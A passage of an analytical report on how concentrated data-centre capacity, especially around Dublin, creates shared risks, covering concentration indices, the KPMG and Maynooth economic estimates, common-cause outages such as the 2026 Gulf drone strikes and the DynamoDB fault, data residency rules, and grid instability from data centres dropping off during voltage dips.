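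Suppose four cloud providers each have 25% of a market. Measured by owner, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If all their data centres are in one city, that city has 100% of the capacity, and the index measured by location is 10,000. Competition between the four would protect customers if one provider raised its prices, but not if the city's power supply failed.

Divided by 10,000, the index is also the chance that two units of capacity picked at random have the same owner or, if it is calculated by location, are in the same place. If a hospital chose its main and backup providers at random from this market, it would have a one in four chance of picking the same company twice, and both providers' capacity would certainly be in the same city.

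For Ireland, the index varies more than tenfold depending on the unit of measurement. Two of these values are minimums because the true shares within a group are not public, and assuming equal shares gives the lowest possible sum of squares.

| Ireland measured by | What the calculation uses | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Region | More than 99% of capacity in Greater Dublin, 2025 | Over 9,800 |
| Owner | Four companies with 77% between them, about 2020 | At least 1,480 |
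| Site | KPMG's 36 sites, 2025 | At least 880 |

A fire confined to one site therefore threatens Irish capacity much less than a fault that affects the whole region. The same method would give at least 1,630 for the European cloud market if Amazon, Microsoft and Google shared their 70% equally. Their shares are unequal, and a more realistic split of 32%, 26% and 12%, invented for illustration, would give about 1,840. That is just above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines.

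### What the index misses

Anyone who uses the index has to decide where to draw the boundaries between places. If Greater Dublin counts as one place, Ireland scores over 9,800, but splitting Greater Dublin into four districts of equal capacity would lower the score to about 2,450, even though no servers had moved. The right boundary depends on the threat. For a fire it is the building, and for a grid failure it may be the whole island.

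Functional concentration is harder to measure. If 100 public services are spread evenly over four providers in four cities, the index is 2,500 both by owner and by location. But if 60 of those services use the same login system, its failure stops all 60, while the loss of any one provider stops 25. Finding such shared dependencies requires a list of what each service depends on, including its suppliers' suppliers. Few organisations have such a list, and the market shares used to calculate the index do not show these dependencies.

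The index also treats every megawatt alike. A hospital's records count the same as a video archive of the same size, and a service that can move to another country within a minute counts the same as one that would need a year. Measured concentration could fall while the market became riskier, if several new providers opened in the same industrial estate or rented their machines from the same hyperscaler. The index is a reasonable first look at market shares, but an emergency planner needs to know which services would stop and for how long.

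### How far Ireland depends on its data centres

The Department of Enterprise (2026) published KPMG's report in June, and the minister called data centres "critical enabling infrastructure" for much of the economy. The report's most quoted figure is €104 billion a year in gross value added, which is the value of what businesses produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it.

KPMG chose the six sectors that depend most on data centres, including health care, finance and retail. Together they added €240 billion of value in 2024. KPMG used a customer survey, sector data and its own assumptions to estimate how much of the sectors' core work depends on data centres. It estimated that €182 billion of the value depends on data centres anywhere in the world, and €104 billion on those in Ireland. The second figure is 19.4% of the national total and corresponds to 876,000 jobs. Building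 and running the data centres accounts for much less, about €2.2 billion and 19,500 jobs, even including suppliers and workers' spending.

The best argument for this approach is that infrastructure is valuable mostly for what other people do with it. The number of staff at a reservoir is a poor measure of its value to the city it supplies. Similarly, a bank that cannot reach its servers cannot make payments, however few people work in the server hall. KPMG also argues that a technology company with both its headquarters and its data centres in Ireland is less likely to leave.

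Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie (2026) reject KPMG's method in *How we all pay for Big Tech*, a working paper from Maynooth University. They accuse KPMG of crediting data centres with large parts of the economy that existed long before them, and write that the claims in its report "do not hold up to any scrutiny" (quoted in Brennan, 2026, *Economic benefits of data centres have been 'exaggerated', report claims*). Irish shops and hospitals would still exist if their software ran in Amsterdam. The researchers put direct employment in the industry at about 3,300, and argue that the money invested in data centres from 2019 to 2024 could have built nearly 50,000 homes.

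Their objection to the €104 billion is sound, and KPMG's own figures support it. The €78 billion difference between €182 billion and €104 billion is Irish activity that already relies on data centres abroad. KPMG also says that retail colocation and enterprise sites are the ones that need to be in Ireland, for uses such as payments and emergency systems, and these hold only about 6% of the capacity. It attributes €89 billion to Irish data centres used by customers for whom delay matters, but few shops or surgeries would notice the slight extra delay of using a data centre in London. KPMG describes the estimate as an illustration of scale rather than a precise attribution, and says the report is not a cost-benefit analysis.

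The Maynooth paper has weaknesses too. It puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 9.4 terawatt-hours, or 23% of national demand, but the CSO's 23% corresponds to 7.7 terawatt-hours. Its comparisons of jobs per unit of electricity would make almost any automated infrastructure look wasteful. Its estimate of 50,000 homes assumes that the builders and money would otherwise have gone into housing, but much of the money came from foreign companies that had no plans to build houses.

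Neither side has settled whether the technology companies would stay in Ireland without their data centres. *Do data centres pay their own way?* (Lynch, 2026) calls the link between the two, "if any", the elephant in the room. The industry-funded study in the Irish Examiner warns that companies already bypassing Ireland could move other investments away as well, but it presents this only as a risk. The most useful evidence would compare what the companies did in Ireland before and during the four years when they could not get new connections in Dublin.

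KPMG's figure is more useful for security planning than its critics suggest, because planners need to know what would stop if the data centres failed tomorrow. Spread over a year, €104 billion is about €285 million a day. The immediate loss in these sectors should be smaller, since some businesses would carry on with paper or with servers elsewhere. But the figure leaves out all customers in the rest of the EU, and value added is a poor measure of harm to patients, such as those whose cancer treatment is cancelled.

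### The protests of November 2026

About two thousand people marched in Dublin on 7 November 2026, according to *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (Conlon, 2026). *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the march as the first national protest against data centres and listed energy bills and a lack of transparency as common complaints. The march was part of two days of action by the campaign Stop Dirty Data Centres (2026), with almost 100 protests in 16 European countries, according to *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (The Irish Times, 2026).

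The main demand was a moratorium on new data centres, which Fearon and colleagues also recommend. Friends of the Earth's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026) justified it by comparing the industry's 23% share of electricity use with its 3,300 direct jobs. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, describes a further aim of stopping large technology companies from concentrating power in their own hands, at a time when the EU wants to at least triple its data-centre capacity.

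A moratorium would keep Ireland's share of European capacity from growing, but almost all the existing capacity would remain around Dublin and under the same owners. It could protect those owners, because a new competitor would have nowhere to build. The government's plan to steer new sites to other regions would make Irish capacity less geographically concentrated, but ownership would stay just as concentrated if the same few companies built those sites. The plan would also place more of Europe's computing on one island.

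## When several data centres fail together

Most organisations protect themselves against the loss of a data centre by keeping a second one ready. If the first fails, they move the service to the second, a process called failover. This works well when the two sites fail for unrelated reasons, but badly when one event can disable both. That is a common-cause failure, like the shared flaw in the water works' turbidity meters.

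### How much a second site helps

Suppose each of two sites is down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once one-millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

The beta-factor model, which engineers developed in the 1970s for safety systems in nuclear reactors, adds shared causes. It splits each site's probability of being down, p, into two parts. A fraction b comes from causes that disable both sites at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one site alone. Both sites are down if a shared cause strikes, which has probability bp, or if each happens to fail on its own, which has probability ((1 − b)p)². Adding the two gives a close approximation:

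P(both down) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 0.001 and b is 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The total is about 50 times the figure for independent failures, even though 95% of each site's downtime is unrelated to the other site. These numbers are illustrative, since cloud providers do not publish their own.

| Design | Chance that every site is down | Average per year |
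|---|---|---|
| Two sites, fully independent | 0.000001 | 32 seconds |
| Two sites, b = 0.05 | 0.0000509 | 26.8 minutes |
| Three sites, b = 0.05 | 0.0000500 | 26.3 minutes |
| Two sites, b = 0.025 | 0.0000260 | 13.6 minutes |

Adding a third site reduces downtime by about half a minute a year, while halving the share of failures with a common cause reduces it by 13 minutes. An operator with two sites therefore usually gains more by making them less alike than by adding another of the same kind.

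The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every site. A third site in another country might escape a flood or a war that stopped the first two, which would lower b. The yearly average can also mislead, because 27 minutes a year could mean one full day every 54 years. Nobody can estimate b well from a few quiet years, because it depends mostly on rare events.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

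Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022, each with three availability zones. In *Now Open*, its announcement of the Bahrain region, AWS told customers that three zones would let them meet their disaster recovery requirements.

On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE. Another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The Stack reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. It places the strikes before sunrise, but the start time given in Alkira's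 *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) converts to 4:51 pm in the UAE.

The region lost two of its three zones. The third kept running, but Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of AWS's notices, reports that some services there were affected because they depended on the damaged zones. Many databases keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. This prevents a copy that is cut off from the others from diverging. With two zones gone, the surviving copy may hold all the data but still be unable to accept new entries.

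Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. The ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem also went down, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

Bahrain had lost only one zone, so moving to the other two should have worked. Kong, whose software connects other companies' programs, tried this on 2 March but found that critical AWS services were not responding anywhere in the region, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

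The estimates of how long recovery would take grew from a day to months. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company with customers in both regions, shows how:

| Date in 2026 | State of the two regions |
|---|---|
| 2 March | AWS expects recovery to take "at least a day" |
| 26 March | MongoDB urges customers in both regions to move their data out immediately |
| 1 April | Bahrain has stopped working, and nobody can recover data held only there |
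| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones |

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that further disruption in April took a second Bahrain zone offline. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones in September and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. According to Sentivel, which also reproduces AWS's notices, AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand".

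Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they had copied out in time, according to an AWS notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). But a bank in Dubai that had chosen Bahrain for its backup because it was close would have lost access to both sites within about a month.

Availability zones protect better against accidents than against attacks. A fire in one building doesn't make a fire in another more likely, but an attacker can target several buildings because they have the same owner. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any military work ran in those buildings. If RUSI is right, a hospital or bank could not have made itself safer by checking that its data centre had no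 military customers.

### A software fault in Northern Virginia

In October 2025 a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services for 14 and a half hours without damaging any equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets back the numerical address of a working machine.

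AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, writes lists of addresses, and another, the Enactor, puts the newest list into use. For safety, three copies of the Enactor run independently in three availability zones.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor was applying an old list unusually slowly. A second Enactor applied a much newer list and then began to delete outdated ones. The slow Enactor had checked at the start that its list was the newest, but this was no longer true, and it overwrote the new list with the old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old list, which was now in use. This emptied DynamoDB's entry in the address book and left an inconsistency that prevented all three Enactors from repairing the entry.

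Running the Enactors in three zones gave no protection because they all ran the same program and wrote to the same record. Having three copies would have helped if one had crashed, but all of them were working and the fault arose from the way they interacted.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but other systems had failed in the meantime. AWS keeps track of its physical servers through short leases, which a management program has to keep renewing. The program relied on DynamoDB, so the leases lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the program.

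New servers then started without working network connections, because another system had a backlog. Health checks wrongly marked healthy machines as failed, and the automatic failover system took them out of service. At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers switched off automatic failover to bring the machines back.

Servers that were already running kept working, so customers who had enough of them did better than those who needed new ones. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although recent changes were slow to arrive. A plan to start backup servers in the same region during the outage would have failed for much of it.

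The outage also partly affected other regions. Some customers there could not sign in to the management console, and Redshift, a data-analysis service, rejected certain users in every region because it checked their details in Northern Virginia. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, so other regions had evidently been running the same flawed software.

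### A fire in South Korea

The South Korean government lost data for a simpler reason, a battery fire. On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon, when one ignited. The batteries were part of the backup power supply and stood close to the servers. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out.

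The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and staff shut down the rest to protect them. The government first counted 647 affected systems and later 709. People could not use the post office's banking service, the main website for official documents or digital identity cards. Restoring everything took about three months.

One system, G-Drive, had no surviving copy. Around 125,000 civil servants kept work files on this shared government storage service, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes. Officials said G-Drive was too large to back up elsewhere. That is hard to accept as a technical reason, because commercial providers routinely copy far larger amounts, but a backup may have been too expensive for the budget.

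The government had a warning in October 2022, when a battery fire at a private data centre near Seoul disabled KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. It then tightened the rules for private operators. The head of the Daejeon centre said at the time that the centre could restore its own systems within three hours.

For G-Drive, b was effectively 1 for fire because everything was in one building. A weekly copy in another city would have saved nearly all the files, even if staff had needed days to load them. This would not have required a second cloud provider or instant failover.

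### Later outages in 2026

The Gulf strikes caused the longest outage of 2026, but a software fault at Microsoft in November affected far more people. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and the services that depend on it were down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 12 November, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes Exchange Online, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems. The outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations or went back to paper, and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted.

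Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to Exchange Online. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled all three. Because of the defect, servers stopped responding and their traffic moved automatically to the remaining servers, which then became overloaded. Barriers meant to confine the failure to one group of servers did not work, and at its peak the failure affected more than 80% of the servers.

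Three weeks earlier, on 20 October, an underground cable fault had cut the power to one of Google's three London zones. A fault in a programmable logic controller kept the emergency generators from taking over before the batteries ran out (Google Cloud, 2026). The disruption lasted about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals, according to Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026). Although only one zone had lost power, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) warned of errors in some services across the whole London region.

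Heat is another shared cause. On an exceptionally hot day in July 2022, several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed simultaneously at a Google data centre in London, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*.

Operators also make mistakes. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Microsoft accidentally removed network routes in July 2026, disrupting its services in the western United States for five hours. Haranas attributes most of the year's major outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyber attacks.

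### Whether the remaining regions can carry the load

The Microsoft outage became worse because the remaining servers could not handle the traffic of the failed ones. The same can happen between regions when the traffic from a failed region exceeds the spare capacity of the others.

Suppose a provider has 100 units of capacity, half of it in one region, and every region runs at 60% of capacity. The large region carries 30 units of work. If it fails, the other regions can take on only 20 of those units, because they are already using 30 of their 50 units of capacity. The remaining ten units, a third of the displaced work, cannot be run.

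Suppose the same provider has three equal regions. Each has 33.3 units of capacity and carries 20. If one fails, the other two have 26.7 units to spare between them. They can take all 20 and would then run at 90% of capacity.

If a region with a share s of total capacity fails while every region is running at a fraction u of its capacity, the remaining regions can absorb the lost work only if u is no more than 1 − s. Concentration therefore makes resilience more expensive, because a provider with half its capacity in one region has to leave half its machines idle to be safe, while one with three equal regions can use two-thirds of them.

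Ireland has perhaps a tenth of the EU's data-centre activity. If every data centre in the Union ran at 60% of capacity, the rest could absorb the loss of Ireland's by running at about 67%. This calculation understates the risk, because one provider's customers cannot simply use another's spare machines, and some providers have much more than a tenth of their European capacity around Dublin.

AI makes the problem harder because it needs specialised chips, which are scarce. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity for running AI models has become. If those chips were running at 95% of capacity in every region, losing a region with a tenth of them would leave the others with room for less than half of its AI work. A hospital might then be able to move its records to Frankfurt but not its model for reading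 scans.

Providers can decide in advance which work to drop. Training a new model can usually wait a week, so a provider could stop training jobs to free capacity for hospitals, if its contracts allow this and it knows which customers are hospitals. Customers can also reserve capacity elsewhere, but they pay for it even if they never use it.

### Several zones, regions or providers

A customer can spread a service over several zones in one region, over several regions of one provider, or over several providers.

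| Design | Protects against | Remaining weakness | Cost | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several zones | A fire or power failure in one building | Software shared by the region; attacks on several buildings | Lowest | Low, since the provider does most of the work |
| Several regions | Loss of a whole region | Software that the provider runs worldwide | Higher: spare machines and constant copying over long distances | Moderate, since the customer has to manage delayed copies and practise the move |
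| Several providers | Failure of one provider's systems | Suppliers that both providers use; faults in the customer's own software | Highest: two sets of skills, tools and tests | High |

Part of the cost of redundancy depends on the number of sites. If a service running on two sites must survive the loss of one at full load, each site must be able to carry the whole load, so the customer pays for 200% of the capacity it needs. With three sites, each must be able to carry half the load, for a total of 150%, and with four, each must be able to carry a third, for a total of 133%. Adding sites reduces the number of spare machines but gives staff more to manage.

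Distance also slows copying between regions. Within a region, a change can reach a second zone and be confirmed in about a millisecond, but the round trip between Dublin and Frankfurt takes at least 11 milliseconds. A task that makes 50 changes, each waiting for the last to be confirmed, would take more than half a second instead of a twentieth of a second. Most designs with several regions avoid this delay by confirming a change at once and copying it afterwards, so a sudden failure can destroy the last few seconds of data. Losing payments this way would matter much more to a bank than losing a few turbidity readings would to the water works.

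Spreading systems across several zones was not enough in the Gulf, but MongoDB expected customers with databases in several regions to see little or no effect. Using several regions also helped during the DynamoDB failure in October 2025. It would not have helped a hospital using Exchange Online in November 2026, when the service failed worldwide. The hospital would have needed a second email system from another company, and staff who knew about it and had passwords for it.

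Christian suggests that a company run its main systems on AWS in the Middle East and keep an emergency copy with Microsoft or Google in Europe. But the differences that make it hard to switch providers also make it expensive to use two. The water works would have to build and test its dosing adviser twice, or use only features that both providers offer. Rarely used settings can also come to differ between the two providers until the backup no longer works.

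Failover can itself fail. In October 2025 AWS's customer support system moved to another region as designed, but a related system then returned incorrect information about customers' accounts and locked legitimate users out. Regular failover exercises, which the law requires of some firms, would expose many such faults. But moving one small service on a quiet Sunday is a weak test, because in a real regional failure thousands of customers would try to move at the same time.

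InfoQ (2025) reports that the October outage set off a debate among engineers about whether to use several regions or leave the public cloud. The answer depends on how long a service can be down. The dosing adviser could keep a copy of its model on an ordinary computer at the works, since it only calculates one number from a few readings. That would protect it against every cloud failure described here for the price of one machine, although staff would have to keep the copy secure and up to date. A national payment system cannot do this, and should probably use at least two regions in different countries.

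### When the law keeps data in the country

Data residency rules require certain organisations in the Gulf, often government bodies, banks and hospitals, to keep data within the country. When AWS advised its customers to move to Europe, America or Asia, these organisations could not legally do so and had to endure the outage, according to Christian. The UAE region's three zones were all in one small country, so following the rules meant accepting a large risk shared by all three.

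Governments have these rules because data abroad may be subject to a foreign court or government, and because a state may want to be sure that it can reach its own records if relations with the host country worsen. The rules can protect a country against both risks and still leave it with no copy of its data after an attack. Christian expects that governments may have to amend such laws to allow backups abroad.

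As a precaution, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 for a "data embassy", a set of servers in a Luxembourg data centre that Estonia owns and controls. The agreement gives the servers protection similar to that of an embassy building, so the Luxembourg authorities may not enter the premises without permission. Estonia keeps copies of essential registers there, so the state would still have proof of who its people are and who owns its land if an invader occupied the whole country.

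Ukraine acted much later and more quickly. Its law had required the state to keep important data on servers inside the country until parliament changed it in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then copied their registers to commercial clouds abroad, partly on portable storage devices. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Ukraine kept its digital public services running and expanded them during the war. RUSI cites this, together with Estonia's data embassy, as evidence against relying on data centres within one country.

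Estonia has legal control over its servers, but building a separate site and negotiating a treaty took years. Ukraine gained capacity within weeks but now depends on the goodwill of foreign companies. Encryption can reduce this dependence, because a host cannot read a copy without the key. The state must then also keep the key somewhere that will survive, because the foreign copy would be useless if the only key were destroyed along with a ministry.

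A country that hosts backups also has to be safe. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law to attract foreign data by letting the data stay under the law of its owner's country. A government that had kept its only backup there would have lost it in 2026.

Most organisations in the EU have an easier choice because they can keep backups in another member state, where EU law still applies. An Irish hospital, for example, can keep a copy of its data in Stockholm or Frankfurt. The free movement of data within the EU makes this legal, and it also allowed so much data to gather around Dublin.

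### Whether scale makes outages rarer

Hyperscalers argue that a hospital or ministry is still safer with them than with its own server room. They can afford engineers on duty all night, spare generators and several buildings, and they learn from faults across millions of machines. After the October 2025 outage, AWS apologised but said it had "a strong track record" of keeping its services available.

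AWS publishes a report on each major outage and lists 18 since 2011. Eleven concern its US East region, where the October 2025 failure occurred, and only one concerns its Irish region. A customer that used only the Irish region would therefore have experienced very few major outages in about fifteen years. The list leaves out smaller faults and the Gulf losses.

Organisations that run their own systems have a mixed record. South Korea's government ran its own data centre and permanently lost files that any commercial backup service could have kept. Ireland's health service ran most of its own systems and took more than four months to recover from the 2021 ransomware attack. These are two extreme failures, though, and well-run local server rooms get no news coverage. Hospitals and councils rarely publish their downtime, so nobody can say with confidence how much rarer outages are in the cloud.

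Even if the hyperscalers are right that each customer gets a more reliable service, the country can become more exposed to simultaneous failures. Suppose 100 hospitals have their own server rooms, each down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times, and all move to one cloud service that is down for only 5 hours a year. Total downtime falls from 2,000 hospital-hours a year to 500. But before the move, it was rare for even two hospitals to be down at once, and a neighbour could take urgent patients. Afterwards, all 100 go down together, so no neighbouring hospital has working computers.

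A hospital manager should therefore probably choose the cloud, while a health ministry has reason to worry if every manager makes the same choice. The ministry could keep much of the benefit by having neighbouring hospitals use different providers, or at least different regions, and by making sure each hospital can read its essential records offline. It would need to know which hospitals depend on which data centres, and RUSI finds that most states do not have this information.

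## Electricity and subsea cables as shared dependencies

Data centres with different owners and software can still fail together if they use the same electricity grid or reach their customers through the same subsea cables. Around Dublin, data centres use so much electricity that a sudden change in their demand can also destabilise the grid.

### How the grid and the data centres disrupt each other

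If power stations cannot meet demand, the grid operator has to cut some customers off. Business Post's *Data centres to get one hour’s notice to halve power usage* describes an Irish plan under which data centres must halve their demand within an hour of being asked or risk losing all power. Most could comply and keep working because they have diesel generators. Mark Foley, then head of the grid operator EirGrid, told the Oireachtas in 2021 that data centres would switch these on in an emergency, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres will use generators in case of winter power emergency*.

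A power shortage usually builds up over hours, but a surplus can develop in less than a second. It starts with a fault, such as a lightning strike that short-circuits a line. Voltage drops across a wide area until automatic switches isolate the line, normally within a tenth of a second. Each data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) detects the dip and moves the servers to batteries. The equipment has worked as intended, but dozens of data centres have stopped drawing power from the grid at almost the same time.

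The power stations are now producing more electricity than is being used. The surplus energy speeds up their generators, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. If either goes too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the surplus can turn into a shortage and then a blackout.

### Virginia in 2024 and 2026

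The best-documented case occurred in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reconstructs it in its *Incident Review*. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Many faults clear by themselves, so the line was set to switch itself back on three times from each end. This fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to 25% to 40% of normal.

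About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid without the utility disconnecting any of it. Some sites had an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others used a flywheel and a diesel engine, which staff usually have to switch back by hand. The largest loss came from a control that counts voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, moves the data centre to backup power until somebody intervenes. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

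The eastern North American grid is so large that frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

Nobody had coordinated the line's retry settings with the data centres' counter settings. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry made matters worse by copying designs from site to site. This is another common-cause failure, in which the sites share a setting.

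A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, a single fault caused data centres to drop 2,970 MW. That raised the voltage, which made a second group drop another 1,099 MW. Demand across PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

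Regulators had moved slowly until then. NERC issued a recommendation in 2025 and a stronger alert in May 2026, which asked grid companies for details of large computing sites, including their UPS settings. Texas required large users to stay connected through brief faults from 1 August 2026. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by 31 December. But PJM says the first set will not specify which dips a data centre must tolerate. NERC should add those requirements in 2027, so Virginia's data centres may keep their present settings through another summer.

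### The same problem on a small island

Ireland's grid is far smaller, and it cannot lean on its neighbours in the same way. The cables that carry power to and from Britain do not keep the two grids' frequencies in step. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) lists five events:

| Date | Location of fault | Demand lost (MW) | Share of data-centre demand |
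|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | Limerick | 74 | 16% |
| 13 December 2022 | Dublin | 204 | 34% |
| 26 January 2025 | Dublin | 321 | 44% |
| 8 May 2025 | Dublin | 387 | 52% |
| 6 June 2026 | Dublin | 480 | 52% |

The June loss equals about an eighth of the Republic's average demand. None of the five faults caused a blackout, but each affected only one of a line's three phases, and such faults are milder than those affecting all three. EirGrid's models suggest that some three-phase faults would remove 90% of data-centre demand.

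EirGrid treats 900 MW as the most the island can safely lose at once. A simple formula gives a rough idea why. Spinning generators store energy, and the more they store, the more slowly their speed changes. Just after a loss of demand, frequency rises, in hertz per second, at a rate of

r = f × L / (2E)

where f is the normal frequency, L is the lost demand in megawatts, and E is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. EirGrid used to keep E at 23,000 or more. With f at 50 and L at 900, r is 0.98, just under the permitted maximum of 1. EirGrid has temporarily raised the minimum for E to 28,000, which brings r down to 0.80.

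Data-centre demand peaked at about 1,000 MW in June 2026. Losing 90% of that, or 900 MW, would leave no room for anything else to go wrong at the same time. SONI (2026), which runs Northern Ireland's grid, describes a fault that disconnects a cable exporting 500 MW to Britain and also causes a voltage dip that makes data centres disconnect. The lost export affects the island's generators in the same way as lost demand.

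EirGrid therefore limits exports to Britain and keeps batteries partly empty so that they can absorb a surplus. It has also postponed a trial that would have let wind and solar supply more of the island's power at any one time. Consumers pay for these measures, and some wind power is wasted. EirGrid can also order data centres to use less power, to keep the possible loss of demand within 900 MW. As of June 2026, it planned to introduce a new procedure for this soon.

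As a last resort, wind farms disconnect automatically when grid frequency climbs too high. Irish data centres normally return to the grid within about a minute, and if they return after the wind farms have disconnected, the island could go from too much power to too little.

### What EirGrid wants data centres to do

In April 2026 EirGrid asked the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), to make large users stay connected during faults. Philip Lee's *CRU Seeks Further Representations on Data Centre Fault Ride Through Rules* (2026) explains that once the fault has cleared and the voltage is back to 90% of normal, a data centre would have half a second to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand. Power stations, wind farms and batteries already have to ride through faults.

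Most existing data centres could not comply at first. They could apply for a 24-month exemption, during which EirGrid would cap their average monthly demand. The CRU's technical advisers, TNEI, worry that this may encourage some to avoid the group scheme and apply individually, which could take longer.

Upgrading old equipment is expensive, and Savalia admits that some of it cannot be adjusted. EirGrid has an obvious interest in having its customers pay, so it matters whether the grid could solve the problem itself. EirGrid simulated a future in which data centres use the roughly 2,000 MW they have already contracted for, and a fault removes 1,800 MW of that demand along with a 500 MW export. The grid would need to raise its stored energy to about 60,000 megawatt-seconds and add some 700 MW of batteries, and it would still have to disconnect generators. TNEI independently agreed that there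 was no practical alternative and urged the CRU to approve the rule quickly.

The CRU took further comments until 29 July. On 1 October, *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* (Sargent, 2026) still described the new rules as coming.

### From restricted connections to the 2025 policy

The restrictions on new connections around Dublin came from a different worry, a shortage of power stations and lines. In November 2021 the CRU told grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. They had to consider the data centre's location, whether it could generate its own power and whether it could cut its demand when asked. The CRU said this was not a moratorium, but William Fry, an Irish law firm, calls the result a de facto one. Operators told RTÉ in January 2022 that EirGrid's refusals had shocked them,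 because Foley had spoken warmly of the industry only weeks before.

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 direction. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main requirements for a data centre above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW). It must provide new dispatchable generation, which can run on demand, on its site or nearby, and this generation must also sell power to the wider market. New renewable sources in Ireland must supply at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand, but developers have six years to reach that level. Grid companies can still reject a site in a congested area, and Pinsent Masons reports that the CRU warned of serious constraints around Dublin and Cork.

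The industry welcomed the policy but was less happy by autumn 2026. In October a lobbyist said that connection delays still deterred developers, and that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026). In November three environmental groups challenged the policy in the High Court because it allows data centres to rely on fossil fuels. The CRU's lawyers replied that its primary role was to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026).

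It is too early to judge the policy by what developers have built, because a data centre with its own power plant takes years to complete. The policy also applies only to new connections, so it does not address the 1,000 MW that already disconnects from the grid too easily, or existing customers whose contracts allow them to use more power.

### What on-site generation solves, and its dependence on gas

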